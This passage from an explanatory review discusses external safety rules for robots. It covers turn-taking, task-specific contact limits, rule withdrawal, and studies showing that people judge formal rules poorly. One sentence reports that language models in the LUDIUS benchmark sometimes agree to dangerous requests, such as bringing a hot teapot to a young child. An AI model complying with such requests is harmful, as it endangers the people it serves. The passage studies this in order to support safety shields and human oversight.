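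When no one is in danger, people could take turns. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies turn-taking to robots that block one another. The software detects a stall when the forces from different requirements nearly cancel out. A robot within 6 centimetres of its target may go first. Otherwise, the software picks a robot at random, with a probability proportional to exp(−αc), where c is the number of times that robot has had priority. With α at 1, a robot that has never had priority has an 88% chance of being chosen over one that has had it twice. The robots keep avoiding people, whichever robot has priority.

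### May a user relax a designer's safety rule?

The safest arrangement is to keep the designer's list separate from the user's, so that no command can loosen a safety rule. But then users can't lift a safety rule even when it blocks a task they need. For example, an arm that may never touch anyone can't feed a person who needs help with eating.

Designers can prepare different limits for different tasks. Römer and colleagues allowed no contact while a robot arm sorted blocks. When it took a block from someone's hand, they permitted an impact of up to 0.265 joules, or 0.014 joules if the arm could trap the hand. The limit for feeding was 0.001 joules because the fork might hit an eye. The researchers chose the limit for each task, but a user could select "feeding" without being able to change its limit.

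Letting a language model decide which exceptions to allow would be risky. The best model passed 86% of the safety episodes in *LUDIUS*, which include requests such as bringing a hot teapot to a young child. A separate shield can enforce the designer's limits even when the model agrees to a dangerous request. None of these studies let users relax a designer's safety rule, so they don't show how wisely people would do it.

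### Are rules easier to inspect and repair?

Defenders of external rules accept that the rules can fail, but argue that people can inspect and withdraw them, and that faults are easier to find in a rule than in a network's weights. Ramnauth and colleagues similarly argue that because an overlay's constraints are separate from the base model, designers can adjust them without retraining and state the assumptions behind any guarantee.

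The claim that users can withdraw a constraint is the best supported, since deleting an action mask restores the original policy exactly. But deleting it doesn't undo what the robot did while the mask was in force.

The evidence that people can inspect rules is much weaker. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would always lead a team to win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed a loss. On average, participants answered 45% correctly. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

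In a study by Siu and colleagues, participants tended to approve rules whether or not they worked, and were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Experience with formal methods helped somewhat. Presenting the rules as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such rules interpretable, and found that none had tested this claim on people other than its own authors.

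The rules in the experiment contained 17 to 49 symbols, and participants had to consider every plan that the rules allowed. A single ban on the stove is far easier to understand. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied misconceptions about temporal logic among people trained in it. According to Siu and colleagues, those people made many mistakes when they translated English into formulas but did well when they translated formulas into English. Users may therefore understand each rule on their list and still fail to foresee what ten of them do together.

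Some evidence suggests that external rules make faults easier to locate. Georgescu and colleagues' monitor identifies the assumption that failed, and Agarwal and Raghunathan could replace the camera's estimates with exact positions to see how many collisions perception had caused. But in Römer and colleagues' block-sorting task, the control-barrier filter enforced its constraint and the policy acted as trained, yet the task failed because the two did not work well together. Correcting a rule would not have fixed that. None of these studies tested whether engineers find faults faster in external rules than in retrained networks.
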